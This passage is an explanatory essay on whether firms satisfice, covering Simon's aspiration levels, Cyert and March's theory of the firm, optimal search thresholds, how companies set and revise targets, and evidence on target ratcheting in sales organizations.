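# Do Firms Satisfice? Aspiration Levels and Stopping Rules in Organizations

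## What it means for a firm to satisfice

A firm satisfices when it accepts the first option that meets a standard of "good enough" and stops searching. Herbert Simon proposed the idea in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) as an alternative to economic theory's well-informed decision-maker, who calculates which option is best. His colleagues Richard Cyert and James March built a theory of the firm on it in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Economists, psychologists and management scholars still disagree about how well the idea describes companies and how much satisficing costs those that do it.

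Take a company that makes commercial refrigerators. The board set a profit target of $10 million for the year, and by the end of October the company has earned it. The sales director suspects that customers would tolerate a higher price on the best-selling model. The plant manager knows that the factory scraps too much sheet steel. Nobody has looked seriously at selling in the neighboring country.

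Maximizing means choosing the option with the highest expected value, given what the decision-maker knows and what further search costs. Managers who maximize attach no special importance to the $10 million target. They pursue an idea if they expect the gain to cover the cost. If a pricing study costs $50,000 and they expect it to add $400,000 to profit, they commission it whether or not they have already met the target. If a study of the neighboring market costs $300,000 and they expect $200,000 from it, they don't commission it. Managers who satisfice stop looking for improvements once they have met the target, so they may never learn what the pricing study was worth.

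Both sets of managers stay out of the neighboring country, so an outsider cannot infer satisficing from a company leaving an opportunity alone. The managers differ in their stopping rule, the condition under which they end a search, a project or an expansion. If the expected gain from the market study rose to $500,000, the maximizing managers would pay for it, but the satisficing managers would not notice because they have stopped looking. If the board instead raised the target to $12 million, the satisficing managers would look again at prices and scrap steel, and the maximizers would carry on as before.

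### Simon's argument

Simon began with what the standard model demands of a person. Before choosing, the decision-maker must know the available options, know what each could lead to (with probabilities, if the outcomes are uncertain), and be able to rank all the outcomes on a single scale. The decision-maker must then calculate which option is best. Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such computations in choices of any complexity. He had no survey of managers to support his alternative, and acknowledged that he based it on common experience and some psychology.

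Simon's main simplification was to replace the fine scale of values with a coarse one. A person selling a house might regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. In Simon's notation, the value V(s) of an outcome s is 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not, and the decision-maker looks for an action whose possible outcomes all score 1. The aspiration level is the result that separates success from failure in the decision-maker's eyes. An aspiration level that an organization has written down is a target.

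Satisficing can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. In the two positions he tried, a player who looked only for a clearly winning position, and checked the opponent's replies to moves that seemed to lead there, needed to examine fewer than 100. The saving would be much smaller if clearly won positions were very rare or hard to recognize.

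Simon defended treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000, because the seller may never face that choice. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 before finding out whether anyone will offer more. He added that if extra money matters less and less to the seller, rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory may be a tolerable approximation to the full scale. For companies, the first argument matters more than the second, because they meet acquisition targets, job candidates and product ideas over months or years and can seldom compare them all at once. According to *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), Simon later thought "best so far" summarized his idea better than "good enough".

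A fixed aspiration level may be so high that no option meets it, or so low that nearly every option does. Simon therefore let the level rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so that after a long run of failures some option eventually becomes acceptable. The decision-maker can also widen the search instead of lowering the level, and Simon described those who rely more on widening the search as more persistent. If the refrigerator company had missed its $10 million target, its managers could have cut the target or looked for savings, and the theory alone does not predict which they would have done.

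Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in his companion paper of 1956, which turned from the decision-maker to the environment. He asked how simple a method of choosing could be and still serve an organism well enough in the kind of environment it actually lives in. The two papers together are the core of what he called bounded rationality, meaning reasonable behavior by people with limited knowledge and computing power.

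Economists had a good reply, which was that stopping at a good-enough option can be a way of maximizing, and Simon had partly made this argument himself. In an appendix to the 1955 paper, he showed that a house seller who knew the probabilities of future offers could calculate the best acceptance price for each day. This price is a reservation value, the threshold at which the expected gain from one more look equals its cost, and a seller who uses it is maximizing. The economist George Stigler built an influential theory of search on the same principle in 1961. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, economists still commonly treat a boundedly rational person as someone who maximizes under constraints that include the costs of deciding.

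Simon did not dispute the mathematics, but he objected that a seller needs far more information to set the best threshold than to use one. Setting it, he argued, takes virtually complete knowledge of the distribution of offers in all the periods that matter. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high price, watches the offers and adjusts. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon even granted that in the long run an aspiration level that keeps adapting might lead to the same choices as maximizing with search costs included. That leaves the two sides disagreeing mainly about how people arrive at their thresholds and what happens in the short run.

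### Cyert and March's theory of the firm

The house seller is one person with one thing to sell, but a company has many people who want different things. Simon ran into this difficulty in 1934–35 while studying how Milwaukee managed its playgrounds. The school board and the public works department ran them jointly. The two agency heads seemed to agree on the program's aims, but they constantly quarreled over how to divide spending between maintenance and play supervision. Simon's economics books suggested that they should compare the return on the last dollar spent on each. By Simon's account, they could not, because nobody could measure those returns. One man saw a playground as green space in a gray city, while the other saw it as a place for children to play together under adult guidance.

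Cyert and March treated this kind of disagreement as normal in a large company. They rejected the existing theory's assumptions that firms maximize profit and have perfect knowledge, and described the firm as a coalition whose members include managers, stockholders, workers and suppliers. They named five goals that companies generally have, concerning production, inventory, market share, sales and profit. The members bargain over these, so the resulting goals are compromises. At the refrigerator company, the sales staff want a full warehouse so that no customer waits, the finance director wants less money tied up in stock, and the plant manager wants long, steady production runs regardless of what is selling.

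To maximize, managers would need to know how much market share a one-week cut in waiting time is worth, and they don't. They can still agree on a minimum for each goal. Under a rule Simon had already stated, an outcome is satisfactory if Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i, where Vᵢ is the result on that goal and kᵢ is the aspiration level for it. Artinger and colleagues stress that a decision-maker who follows this rule never has to measure different goals on a common scale. The rule also means that the refrigerator company can comfortably meet its profit target and still have an unsatisfactory outcome because its market share is too low.

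Managers show the same habit when they approve proposals. According to Cyert and March, they generally ask whether the money is available and whether the proposal would improve the health of the organization. A proposal can pass both tests without anyone having compared it with every other use of the money.

Four ideas explain how the coalition makes decisions. One is what Cyert and March called the quasi-resolution of conflict, in which the coalition's members never fully reconcile their goals. They hand each problem to a department, which solves it by its own standards, and they attend to conflicting goals one at a time. The refrigerator company might build up stock in spring to please the sales staff and run it down in autumn to please the finance director, without ever deciding how much stock it should hold.

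Uncertainty avoidance is the tendency to act in ways that don't require forecasts. Managers sign a fixed-price contract for steel, follow standard procedures, and react to this month's orders rather than plan around a guess about demand in five years. Routines remove much of the need to forecast. Augier (2009), in *Cyert March and the Carnegie School*, describes individuals and organizations as often relying on rules of thumb, learned from experience or from others, instead of calculating consequences as the textbook decision-maker would.

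Problemistic search, the idea that later researchers have used most, begins when results fall below the aspiration level and ends when managers find a solution that brings them back up to it. The comparison of actual results with an aspiration level is called performance feedback. Cyert and March also held that people search near the symptom of the problem and near what the company already does. If refrigerator sales fall in the north, managers look first at the northern sales office. If the real cause is a faulty compressor, they may find it late.

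The remaining idea, organizational learning, is that companies change their goals, including their aspiration levels, as well as what they pay attention to and where they search, as they gain experience. A historical aspiration is based on the company's own past results, and a social aspiration is based on the results of comparable organizations. A refrigerator company that earned $10 million last year, and whose closest rival earned $13 million, could judge its results against either figure. Researchers have since written formulas for combining historical and social aspirations.

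Cyert and March used the concept of organizational slack to explain how such a loose arrangement holds together. They measured slack as the difference between a company's total resources and the payments necessary to keep the members of the coalition from leaving. Their examples include dividends higher than stockholders require, wages higher than workers require and prices lower than customers would pay. In the conventional theory slack is zero, at least in equilibrium. Cyert and March thought it was useful because it steadies the company. In good years members receive more than it takes to keep them, and in bad years managers can take some of the excess back before anyone leaves.

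On this view, the refrigerator company's scrap steel and low prices are slack. A maximizer would call them waste and would already have fixed any that lost more money than they cost to fix. Cyert and March would expect managers to leave them alone while results are good, then search hard and find them in the first year that profit falls short of its target.

### Three separate claims

People who say that firms satisfice may mean that managers use thresholds, that thresholds cause firms to earn less profit than they could, or that firms stop growing once they are satisfied. Writers on the subject often treat these claims as one, but any of them can be true while the others are false, and each needs its own evidence.

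Whether managers use thresholds is a question about procedure, so a researcher has to find out which options they looked at, in what order, what they calculated and what made them stop. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are good enough for the purpose in hand. Simon replied that economists who insist that businessmen maximize are content to satisfice when they judge their own theories, and that decision-making inside firms can be observed directly. But observing that managers use a threshold does not show how they chose it. Many companies have a hurdle rate, a minimum expected return that an investment must promise before managers approve it. A company might have picked that rate out of habit or carefully calculated it as the return below which investing loses money, and the minutes of the meeting would show the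 same threshold in either case.

To show that thresholds leave profit unearned, a researcher must compare the company's profit with what it could have earned using the knowledge its managers had or could have bought, minus the cost of buying it. Artinger and colleagues argue that whether satisficing does worse than optimizing depends on the setting. It typically does worse when the decision-maker knows all the options, the possible outcomes and their probabilities. But when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, a simple threshold can do better than an elaborate calculation built on guesses. The refrigerator company's pricing decision is closer to the first case because the company has years of sales records. Entering a new country is closer to the second, so managers who skip a detailed forecast there may give up very little profit.

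The claim that firms stop growing once they are satisfied is about behavior over time, and the theory gives it the least support. Satisficing ends the search for a solution to a particular problem, so the refrigerator company's managers could apply a threshold to every decision, lose nothing by it, and still open a second factory. Simon's aspiration levels rise with success, so a result that pleases managers one year can become the minimum they accept the next. Cyert and March's coalition has goals for sales and market share as well as profit, and slack gives managers money to expand. A maximizing company also stops growing when further expansion would cost more than it brings in. Testing the claim requires evidence of whether companies keep building, hiring and buying other firms after they reach their targets.

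## When stopping at good enough is the best policy

Like the house seller in Simon's appendix, managers who accept the first good-enough option may be maximizing. Jonathan Bendor, in *Bounded Rationality and Politics* (2010), complained that some behavioral researchers don't know this. They assume that a maximizer would inspect every option before choosing, notice that people rarely do, and conclude that they satisfice rather than maximize. To find out whether managers maximize, an observer has to know how high their threshold is and what changes it.

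### Calculating the best threshold

Suppose the refrigerator company wants a new compressor supplier. Testing one supplier's compressor costs $2,000 and reveals how much the company would save by switching. Before the test, every saving between zero and $100,000 is equally likely. There are plenty of suppliers, the company tests them one at a time, and it can always go back to one it tested earlier.

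Let y be the best saving found so far and x the saving that the next supplier would offer. If x is higher than y, the company gains x − y. If not, it keeps y and gains nothing. The expected gain from one more test is therefore E[max(x − y, 0)], where E stands for the average over all the values x might take. The gain shrinks as y rises, because there is less room for improvement. At some value z it exactly equals c, the cost of a test:

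c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

This z is the reservation value. Another test is worth its cost if the best saving so far is below z. If that saving is above z, the company should stop.

The formula covers only the next test, but managers don't need to plan further ahead. Mark Dean (2017) showed why in *Search and Satisficing*, a lecture at Columbia University, by working backwards from the last option. Once the best saving exceeds z, the next test isn't worth its cost. Later tests aren't either, because the best saving found so far can't fall. Below z, one more test is worth its cost even if the company stops straight afterwards. The threshold therefore stays the same throughout the search, however many suppliers remain. Money already spent on tests doesn't affect it, since the company has lost that money whether it stops or goes on.

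With z in thousands of dollars, the chance that the next supplier beats z is (100 − z)/100, and the average improvement when it does is (100 − z)/2, so the expected gain from testing it is (100 − z)²/200. Setting this equal to the test's cost of 2 gives (100 − z)² = 400, so z = 80. One supplier in five offers more than 80, so the company tests five on average, spends 10 and ends up with an average saving of 90. The net result is 80, which equals the reservation value because at z the company is indifferent between keeping z and searching on.

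The same arithmetic works for any other aspiration level (money in thousands of dollars):

| The company accepts anything above | Average number of tests | Average saving accepted | Average spending on tests | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first supplier tested) | 1 | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 |
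| 96 | 25 | 98 | 50 | 48 |

The best aspiration level here is 80. Setting it at 60 costs the company 5, while setting it at 95 costs 22.5, even though 95 is closer to 80. Each extra point adds only half a point to the average saving, but the number of tests doubles between 80 and 90 and doubles again between 90 and 95. A company that insists on more than 96 does no better than one that takes the first supplier it tests. The loss from aiming too high has no limit, whereas aiming too low can cost at most 32.

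The damage would be smaller if managers lowered their aspiration level after a run of failures, as Simon expected them to. Still, the example supports Bendor's point that a level nobody has calculated can just as well be too high as too low. Bendor thought behavioral researchers had almost entirely missed this. They tend to treat satisficing as search with a level that is too low, as in the phrase "merely satisfice".

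An outsider also cannot call a threshold of 60 a mistake without knowing what a test costs. The reservation value would be 60 if each test cost $8,000 and 95 if each cost $125.

### Options that differ in promise and cost

The suppliers all looked alike before testing, but managers usually know something about how their options differ. One project may be a safe bet, another a long shot, and a third may take two years. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, by the economist Martin Weitzman (1979), works out the best policy for such cases. In his model, a searcher named Pandora faces closed boxes, each with its own opening cost, delay and range of possible rewards. She opens as many as she likes and keeps only the best reward.

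Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, using the formula above with an adjustment for interest when results take time. Pandora should always open the closed box with the highest reservation value. She should stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Each reservation value depends only on the box it belongs to, so she doesn't have to compare every possible order of opening the boxes.

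The option to develop first may not be the one worth most on its own. In Weitzman's example, a research department is considering two technologies for making the same product more cheaply, and would use only one even if it developed both. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. The interest rate is 10 percent per period. If the department could develop only one of them, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet the department should start with omega because its reservation value, by Weitzman's formula, is about 58, while alpha's is about 56.

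Omega should be tried first because alpha is still available if omega fails and unnecessary if it succeeds. The order depends on the chance of a result good enough to end the search, so it doesn't matter how bad the other results are. An option that costs c to open and immediately pays R with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a reservation value of R − c/p. If two such options have the same expected net gain, Pandora should first open the one less likely to pay.

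The order makes little difference in this example. Starting with omega yields 56.3 on average, while starting with alpha, the obvious choice, yields 55.9, which is less than 1 percent lower.

Weitzman's rule also makes it harder to recognize a satisficer. Pandora opens the most promising boxes first, so the reward she will settle for falls as the search goes on. Simon's satisficers also lower their standards after repeated failures. Managers who accept in June what they refused in January could therefore be following either rule.

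Weitzman acknowledged that the rule doesn't cover opening several boxes at once, abandoning a project halfway, or learning about one box from the contents of another. A limit on the number of boxes that can be opened can also change the order. For example, a department with money for only one project should choose alpha. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Laura Doval (2017) allowed the searcher to take a box without opening it, as a company might sign with a supplier it hasn't tested. Both the order and the stopping rule can then differ from Weitzman's.

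When choices are more complicated, the best way to search can be impossible to calculate. Artinger and colleagues describe a laboratory study by Xavier Gabaix and colleagues in which people paid to uncover information about their options. Weitzman's method gives the best sequence for three options with one unknown feature each, but the full calculation was not feasible for eight options with nine features each. Participants instead looked one step ahead, comparing stopping now with stopping after one more piece of information.

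### Known and unknown odds

The compressor calculation works because the company knows the odds of every possible saving. Artinger and colleagues call this situation risk. They call it ambiguity when decision-makers can list the possible outcomes but don't know the odds, and uncertainty when they can't even list the outcomes. Economists often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" interchangeably. Without known odds, the calculation can go badly wrong.

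Suppose the managers believe that savings run up to 100, but no supplier can save them more than 80. If they hold out for more than 80, as they calculate they should, they will test suppliers forever. A rival with a rough aspiration level of 60 would net 62, which is very close to the best possible result. But a low threshold isn't always safer. If savings ran up to 200, the rival would net about 127 instead of the roughly 172 it could have had.

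Statisticians have a general account of when rough rules beat careful estimates. They divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error from using a rule too simple for the facts, and variance is the error from estimating the rule's numbers from whatever sample was available. Noise is the error that nobody can remove. Adding detail to a rule usually reduces bias but increases variance, and a rule with nothing to estimate has no variance.

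A detailed rule can need a great deal of data before it outperforms a simple one. Artinger and colleagues cite a study that compared splitting an investment equally among stocks with calculating the best mix from past returns. With 25 stocks, the calculation needed about 250 years of data to outperform the equal split. They also cite a study of three industries in which a single cutoff, the number of days since a customer's last purchase, predicted future purchases at least as well as a sophisticated statistical model. Simple rules do best when data are scarce or when one consideration outweighs all the others combined. Across 63 datasets, their advantage disappeared as the samples grew.

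This is only indirect evidence about stopping rules, because predicting which customers will return differs from deciding when to stop searching, and splitting money equally involves neither search nor an aspiration level. Artinger and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tested these rules on prediction problems because it was convenient.

Their closest business example is online used-car sales. Nearly all the dealers studied by Artinger and Gigerenzer started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competitors waited less before cutting, which makes sense because they find out sooner that a price is too high. The dealers had evidently adapted a simple rule to their markets, but this doesn't show that they earned as much as they could have.

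The economist Charles Manski proposed a way to calculate an aspiration level without knowing the odds. The decision-maker chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning the gap between the result and the best possible result. In an experiment reported in *When and How to Satisfice*, participants broadly followed his predictions about how to satisfice, but not about when. Yudistira Permana (2018) reanalyzed the participants' aspiration levels in *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion* and found them closer to those of an expected-utility maximizer who regards all payoffs as equally likely than to those Manski predicted. People who don't know the odds may assume their own and then maximize expected utility.

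### Whether satisficers find the best option in the end

A company that faces the same choice repeatedly can learn from its results without estimating odds. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009) modeled such a learner mathematically in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*. They found that satisficing can lead to optimal behavior in the long run in one class of problems, while in all others the learner ends up behaving sensibly but not optimally.

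A simple case shows how both can happen. The refrigerator company buys steel from one of two mills. It stays with a mill as long as deliveries arrive on time and switches after any late one. If one mill is never late, the company will eventually end up with that mill and stay, which is the best it can do. Suppose instead that one mill is on time 90 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. The company stays with the better mill for an average of ten deliveries before switching, and with the worse mill for five. Over the long run, about 87 percent of its deliveries arrive on time. That is better than the 85 percent it would get by choosing at random, but worse than the 90 percent it would get by sticking with the better mill.

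The company never settles on a mill because it treats every late delivery as a reason to leave, and even the best mill available is sometimes late. Bendor describes the mistake as assuming that "optimal" means "perfect".

A company with a longer memory and a more flexible standard can do better. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Case Based Optimization*, studied a decision-maker who remembers how each option performed. They showed that choices become optimal in the long run if the aspiration level adjusts realistically and ambitiously. Realistic adjustment moves it toward the results actually achieved, while ambitious adjustment sets it high enough, at the start or from time to time, to make the decision-maker try the alternatives. A company that became content too early might never find out that an option it hadn't tried was better.

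Settling for less makes learning easier. Computer scientists study the same problem as multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines with unknown payout rates. *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* gives methods for a learner who wants only an option above a set level. If such an option exists, the learner's expected total shortfall from that level stays below a fixed limit, however long the learning continues. But a learner can keep this shortfall small and still miss a much better option.

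### Telling a maximizer from a satisficer

A maximizer and a satisficer may both use a threshold, so the way to tell them apart is to look at what changes it. A maximizer's threshold depends on search costs and expected prospects. If the price of a compressor test rises from $2,000 to $8,000, the maximizing company's threshold falls from 80 to 60. If every supplier's saving goes up by 10, the threshold goes up by 10. A wider spread of savings also raises the threshold, because it improves the chance of finding a very large one. If savings ranged only from 25 to 75, the average would still be 50, but with a $2,000 test the threshold would drop from 80 to about 61.

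A satisficer's threshold depends on its own past results and those of its peers. Satisficing managers who saved $70,000 the last time they changed suppliers may demand at least that much again, whatever a test now costs. If a close rival announces that it saved $90,000, they may raise their demand.

But past results and rivals' results can also contain information about prospects. A maximizer who doesn't know what suppliers can offer would reasonably expect more after hearing about the rival's $90,000. Klaus Adam (1999) showed in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* that reservation values remain the best policy for many kinds of searcher who learn as they go, so a maximizer's threshold can move with past finds. In one classic puzzle, an employer sees applicants in random order, can't call anyone back, and wants to hire the very best. The employer's best policy is to let the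 first 37 percent go by and then hire the first applicant who is better than all of them, so the optimal threshold comes entirely from past experience.

The difference also becomes harder to detect over time. Satisficers who keep adjusting their thresholds may end up with ones that suit their costs and prospects, as the car dealers seem to have done. The test therefore works best soon after a change that affects only one side of the comparison. A rise in testing fees is a good example, because it raises the cost of search without altering anyone's past results.

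Suppose a favorable exchange rate lifts the refrigerator company's profit above its target in March. Managers learn nothing about compressors from this windfall, so maximizing managers would go on testing suppliers as before, or test more if lack of cash had been holding them back. Satisficing managers would test fewer, because the year's profit is already good enough.

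## How organizations set and revise their targets

To predict when satisficing managers will stop searching, a researcher has to know their aspiration level. Cyert and March wrote a formula for how that level changes from year to year, and researchers still disagree about which version fits real companies.

### Formulas for an aspiration level

A historical aspiration follows the company's own results with a delay:

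A(t) = αA(t−1) + (1−α)P(t−1)

Here A(t) is the aspiration level for year t, P(t−1) is the previous year's performance, and α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is close to 1, managers keep their old standard for a long time. If α is 0, they expect exactly what the company achieved the year before.

Suppose the refrigerator company's managers consider a 10 percent return on assets satisfactory, α is 0.75, and the company earns 14 percent every year:

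| Year | Aspiration level (%) | Return (%) | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 14 | 3 |
| 3 | 11.75 | 14 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 12.31 | 14 | 1.69 |

Each surplus is three-quarters of the one before. The company earns the same return in year 4 as in year 1, but past success has made that return less satisfying. A return of 12 percent, which would have pleased the managers in year 1, would disappoint them in year 4. To keep the surplus at 4 points, the company would have to raise its return by one point every year.

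A shortfall also shrinks over time because the target falls. If the company earned 6 percent every year instead, the shortfall would go from 4 points to 3 and then 2.25, even though earnings had not improved.

A social aspiration is usually the average result of the other firms in the industry. Cyert and March combined it with the firm's own history in a single weighted average:

A(t) = a₁A(t−1) + a₂P(t−1) + a₃C(t−1)

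C is the performance of comparable firms, and the three weights add up to 1. Bromiley and Harris (2014), in *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations*, describe two alternatives. In the separate model, managers compare results with the firm's past and with its peers, without merging the two standards. In the switching model, a firm below the industry average aspires to reach the average, while a firm above it aspires to beat its last result by 5 percent.

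These formulas can give very different aspiration levels. Suppose the refrigerator company has earned 14 percent for years in an industry that averages 8 percent. In a well-known study, Greve put 80 percent of the weight on the industry average, which would give the company an aspiration level of 9.2 percent. The switching model gives 14.7 percent. If the return then falls to 12 percent, the company has succeeded by the first formula but failed by the second. Bromiley and Harris think it unlikely that a firm with a long record of high performance would aspire to less than it has been achieving.

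### Studies of written targets

Researchers could avoid much of this guesswork by looking at the targets companies actually set, but few have done so. In *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, Luo and Shinkle (2024) counted only eight earlier published studies that measured aspiration levels directly.

Some of the first evidence came from *Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992), which studied groups of business students playing the top managers of simulated companies in a business game. A simple rule best described their goals. A team starts from its previous goal and adjusts it according to how far the latest result was above or below that goal. The historical formula is a rule of this kind, since it can be rewritten as A(t) = A(t−1) + (1−α)[P(t−1) − A(t−1)]. The teams were also persistently optimistic, and they didn't always adjust in small steps.

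Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, found the same pattern in the budget targets of bank branches. A branch's new target was higher if its old target had been higher and if it had beaten that target by more. But the new target tended to be lower than the branch's own record alone would suggest if the branch had outperformed similar branches, and higher if it had lagged behind them. Mezias and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that managers expect similar units to perform similarly and try to close the gaps.

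Luo and Shinkle collected the sales targets in executives' bonus plans, which US public companies disclose to their shareholders. In 2016, for example, Apple tied part of its chief executive's bonus to $215.6 billion in sales. Across 388 companies between 2006 and 2016, a company's sales target was about $84 million higher for every extra $100 million in the previous year's sales, but only about $5 million higher for every extra $100 million in the previous year's target. The sales of the median firm in the industry made no detectable difference.

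Weights like these imply an α of about 0.06, far below the 0.75 in the example. With an α that low, a surplus of 4 points would shrink to about a quarter of a point within one year. The exact figure is unreliable, because last year's targets and last year's sales were so highly correlated (0.98) that their effects are hard to separate. A bonus target may also differ from the result that executives privately consider good enough.

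Luo and Shinkle found that peers' results helped to predict companies' targets for return on assets and earnings per share. The result for sales doesn't show that companies ignore each other, because the median firm's sales in dollars are a poor yardstick for a company many times its size.

The results also depend on which peers a firm is compared with. For sales targets, the averages of the top 5 percent and the top 25 percent of the industry were significant predictors. The averages of the whole industry, the top 20 percent and the five most similar firms were not, and the average of the top 10 percent had a *negative* effect. It is hard to see why managers would follow the top 5 percent and the top 25 percent but react against the top 10 percent. More likely, none of these groups matches the rivals that managers have in mind.

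Researchers still disagree about whether firms aim higher than their own past results and their peers' results would suggest. Keum and Ryan (2023), in *Strategic Upward Striving Toward $100 Million Revenue*, note that studies of bank branches and car dealers found no such tendency, although Lant's students had been optimistic. They argue that firms do aim higher when a round number is within reach. As annual revenue approached $100 million, firms' growth rose by two to four percentage points, with no sign of lower profitability or less efficient investment. They infer that managers normally build slack into their goals and let their firms grow more slowly than they could.

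That would be evidence that firms could earn more than their ordinary targets require. But firms that crossed the threshold also gained new institutional investors, more coverage from analysts and the press, and higher pay for their chief executives, so even managers who maximize would hurry to reach it.

### Aspirations inferred from accounts

Most researchers who study aspirations infer a company's target instead of observing it. They calculate an aspiration level from the company's past results and its industry's results, both taken from published accounts, and check whether the gap between performance and that level predicts what the company did next.

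Bromiley and Harris compared how well the competing formulas fit data on three outcomes: research and development spending, disagreement among analysts about future earnings (a sign of risk), and serious misstatement of accounts. In 18 comparisons, the separate model fit best nine times, the switching model eight times, and the weighted average, the version closest to Cyert and March's own, once.

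The weights are another reason to doubt the single average. The best-fitting weight on the industry was 10 percent in explaining analysts' disagreement and misstatement, but 60 percent in explaining research spending. If a company had one aspiration level, the weight shouldn't depend on which of its decisions a researcher is trying to explain. The samples differed, which may account for some of the gap. Managers may also use different comparisons in different arguments, and Bromiley and Harris suggest that some do so to make a result look good or bad.

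They also found that one year of past results worked better than several. They think this fits corporate life, where last year's figures appear in every plan and budget while older ones are soon forgotten. The finding also fits the fast adjustment of bonus targets in Luo and Shinkle's study.

However, a formula that predicts behavior well may not match the target managers had in mind. A researcher who tests for satisficing with the wrong formula may count a company as satisfied when its managers think they are failing.

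### Target ratcheting

People in companies often have to meet targets that someone else set. *Incentive and Sorting Effects of Challenging Performance Targets* (2025) examines how a target's difficulty affects sales. It uses unusual weather, which makes a store's monthly target harder or easier to reach without anyone changing it. Staff sold more per day when the target was challenging but achievable.

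Target ratcheting is the practice of raising a target after good results. A superior who doesn't know how much a salesperson could sell learns something from a record month, so it seems sensible to ask for more. But a salesperson who expects this has a reason to sell less. One worker told the ethnographer Mathewson, whose book appeared in 1931, that the only protection was "never to work at anything like full capacity".

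Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, set out the salesperson's calculation in a simple model. The best level of sales is

s = β(1 − δλ) − θ

where β is the commission rate and θ reflects how much the person dislikes the extra work. The ratcheting rate λ is the amount by which one more unit of sales raises next month's goal, and δ is the weight the person gives to next month's pay. If λ is 0.6 and next month matters as much as this one, a salesperson who earns 10 pesos of commission on an extra sale loses 6 of them a month later.

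Their evidence comes from CCU, the largest drinks producer in Chile. Until August 2016, supervisors in about half of its salesforce set monthly goals as they saw fit. Some ratcheted heavily and others hardly at all. The company then moved everyone to one published formula:

Goal = 0.25 × last month's sales + 0.15 × sales two months ago + 0.10 × sales three months ago + 0.50 × sales in the same month last year

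This is a purely historical aspiration, unaffected by peers or the previous goal, but it still ratchets. An extra 100 pesos of sales in March raises April's goal by 25 pesos, May's by 15, June's by 10 and the following March's by 50, a total of 100. If commission depended only on the margin over the goal, a patient salesperson would gain nothing overall from the extra sales.

But the formula was a relief to salespeople whose supervisors had ratcheted hard, and their sales rose more than those of colleagues whose supervisors had been lenient. Bojilov and colleagues estimate that reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19 percent on average, and that removing it altogether would have raised them by 34 to 39 percent. They call the second estimate an upper bound because no company could credibly promise never to use past sales again.

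Daily records from after the change show when people eased off. The comparison is with days on which a salesperson had reached less than 80 percent of the monthly goal:

| Share of the monthly goal already reached | Difference in that day's sales |
|---|---|
| 80–90% | −8.3% |
| 90–100% | −11.8% |
| 100–110% | −18.1% |
| 110–120% | −23.4% |
| More than 120% | −27.0% |

The salespeople had a good financial reason to slow down, because every extra sale made later goals harder. Commission also stopped rising at 125 percent of the goal, which may explain some of the drop at the top. The table is also consistent with satisficing, and one salesperson said in a union document, "I just meet the goals". But people who ease off near a target may be maximizing their own pay over time while the company loses sales.

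Retail store managers also seem to hold back sales to keep their next target from rising. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, found that managers with good sales in the first three quarters cut back their sales activity in the fourth. Those who did were more likely to beat the next year's target.

Other workers hardly react to ratcheting. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, in *Complexity and the Ratchet Effect*, ran two field experiments with 3,000 warehouse workers whose pay scheme was complicated. The workers responded strongly to the incentives but held back very little effort to protect their future pay rates. The final version of the study, *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (2025), argues that the complexity hid the ratchet, so workers put in more effort than fully rational ones would have. Bojilov and colleagues point out that the warehouse workers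 were new, while CCU's salespeople had had years to learn how their goals moved.

The evidence for the ratchet effect is also weaker among high-level managers and executives. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024), in *The Ratchet Effect*, used nine annual surveys of this group. Their targets rose after good years, but the managers then rated the new targets as easier to reach. This can happen if a manager finds a way to earn an extra $2 million a year and the target goes up by only $1 million. Managers in that position have little reason to hold back to keep future targets low, and Matějka and colleagues reject the ratchet effect for them.

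In LSE Accounting's *Target Ratcheting*, Wim Van der Stede describes a survey of 666 businesses and business units. Firms commonly lowered well-performing managers' earnings targets after a miss, but rarely did so for weaker performers, whose targets went up after success and stayed up after failure.

Superiors can also use peers' results to decide how far to raise a target. IESE Business School describes a study of 376 branches of a travel company. If one branch has a record year while similar branches don't, the gain may be temporary luck, and a higher target would punish the branch for it. If all of them improve, the gain is more likely to last. A maximizer would also make this comparison, so making it isn't evidence of satisficing.

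### Absolute, average-based and rank-based aspirations

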